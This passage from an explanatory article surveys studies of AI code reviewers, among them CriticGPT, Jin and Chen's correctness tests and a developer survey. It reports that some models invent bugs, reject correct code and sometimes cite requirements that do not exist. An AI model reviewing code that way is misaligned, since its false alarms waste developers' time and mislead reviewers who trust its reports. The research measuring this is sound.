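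The experiment was small. In the researchers' statistical model, a GPT-4 review left the odds of finding a planted problem almost unchanged, but the margin of error includes anything from about half the odds to about double. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant either. Most of the planted problems affected how easy the code was to maintain, not whether it gave correct results. An earlier experiment with 85 participants, which Tufano and colleagues cite, found that seeing existing comments can help reviewers find certain bugs they would otherwise overlook.

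GPT-4 is now old, so the complete review may better reflect how a strong AI reviewer helps people today. Developers who received it reported nearly all the planted problems, but they still spent time reading and verifying the comments. Because every comment was true, we can't tell from this part of the experiment how often people would accept a convincing false one.

### Critics that find real bugs and invent others

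In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to write reviews that would help people rate code for RLHF.

If a critic is trained on ordinary code, raters who can't find the bugs can't tell whether the critic has found them. The researchers therefore paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in AI-written code and describe each one. Contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code. They knew which bugs the critiques should mention, so they were less likely to prefer a critique for its style alone.

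CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and had about 50 minutes per task. For naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know certain Python libraries. They also say some people could surely have beaten the model.

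But CriticGPT reported imaginary bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer false claims than CriticGPT did. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, much like the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment.

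In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in answers that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these answers weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and 24 percent of the time found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters without critiques found one 6 percent of the time. Part of the gap arises because CriticGPT had picked out the more suspicious answers, and some second raters may have believed its critiques without checking them.

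The code in these tests was short and contained in a single file, unlike the large changes that AI agents now submit. *Justified or Just Convincing?* describes later work on "prover-verifier games", which train a model to write reasoning that a checker can follow, with benefits that carry over to human checkers.

### Do AI reviewers take shortcuts too?

An AI reviewer could also judge code by how it looks. *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning* (Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues, 2026) had two models compare 146 pairs of Java code before and after refactoring, which means reorganising code or renaming parts of it without changing what it does. ChatGPT 5-mini preferred the refactored version 91.8 percent of the time and LLaMA 4 Scout 82.9 percent, in agreement with human reviewers. The researchers traced some disagreements to superficial style cues and others to missing context or misread meaning.

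This is only weak evidence of a shortcut, because the models were asked which version was clearer and easier to maintain, and style is part of that judgment. The high agreement is also hard to interpret. The refactored version always came second and always counted as the right choice, so a model that picked the second version without reading either would have scored 100 percent.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested correctness directly. They took more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked five models whether the code met its description. The models couldn't run anything. Sometimes they had to answer only yes or no, and sometimes they also had to explain a "no" and fix the code. These are the results for three of the models on the HumanEval exercises:

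| Model | Rejected correct code: yes or no only | Rejected correct code: explain and fix | Accepted faulty code: yes or no only | Accepted faulty code: explain and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |

All three models became stricter when asked for an explanation and a fix. Claude's sensitivity (*d′*) rose only slightly, from about 2.6 to 2.9, while its criterion (*c*) moved further towards rejection, from 0.67 to 1.07. Kaufman and Murali's programmers leaned towards acceptance, with a criterion of −0.33, although they were judging a different kind of code.

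A strict AI reviewer creates extra work because somebody has to deal with its false alarms. Suppose 900 of 1,000 functions are correct. With yes-or-no answers, GPT-4o would flag about 98 of the faulty functions and 236 of the correct ones, so 29 percent of its warnings would be real. If it had to explain and fix errors, it would flag all 100 faulty functions but also 659 correct ones, and only 13 percent of its warnings would be real. Developers who have dismissed several false warnings may check later ones less carefully.

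Style complaints were a small share of the reasons the models gave for rejecting correct code. In 48.2 percent of these explanations, a model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input as proof. In another 14.1 percent, it invented a requirement. The stated reasons may not be what produced the verdicts, but they don't suggest that the models judged mainly by style.

The models are older, and current ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. Jin and Chen's remedy, which is to run both the original code and the model's proposed fix on tests, would also suit newer models. If the original passes and the fix changes nothing that matters, the complaint was probably unfounded. A person can then compare how the two versions behave instead of judging how convincing the complaint sounds.

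### Popular with developers, but not a cure for overload

AI review is already routine in some workplaces. In the public projects that Duma and colleagues studied, AI tools were the only reviewers of about two-fifths of agent-written changes. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company and found that 82 percent had used AI to review code. Among those asked about its effects, 78 percent said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4 percent said it had reduced it. Sixty-eight percent said AI had made their reviews faster, and 11 percent said it had made them slower.

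Yet developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the number of changes (a correlation of 0.16). That doesn't mean AI review slowed them down, because people with too much to review have more reason to try it. One interviewee wrote a review agent after realising that reviews could take up eight hours a day. Each review may also have become faster while the number of changes grew even more quickly.

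The developers liked the tools but saw faults in them. Fifty-four percent said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46 percent worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. One said that some comments seem plausible but make no sense, and that people introduce problems by changing sound code in response. These are impressions, and nobody counted the defects that reached users. People who think AI has improved their reviews may be noticing the extra comments. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment produced longer reviews but did not find more of the planted problems.

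Of the developers who saw AI comments on changes they were reviewing, 89 percent said they had checked whether the comments were valid, and 57 percent had used them to understand the change or decide where to look. Newman and colleagues collected strategies that developers found helpful for most of the main difficulties with AI review, such as giving the AI project-specific instructions or running it several times, but found none for over-reliance. One interviewee sometimes looks at the line an AI comment refers to and reaches a conclusion before discussing it with the AI. This protects against a bad comment, but not against a fault on a line the AI didn't mention.
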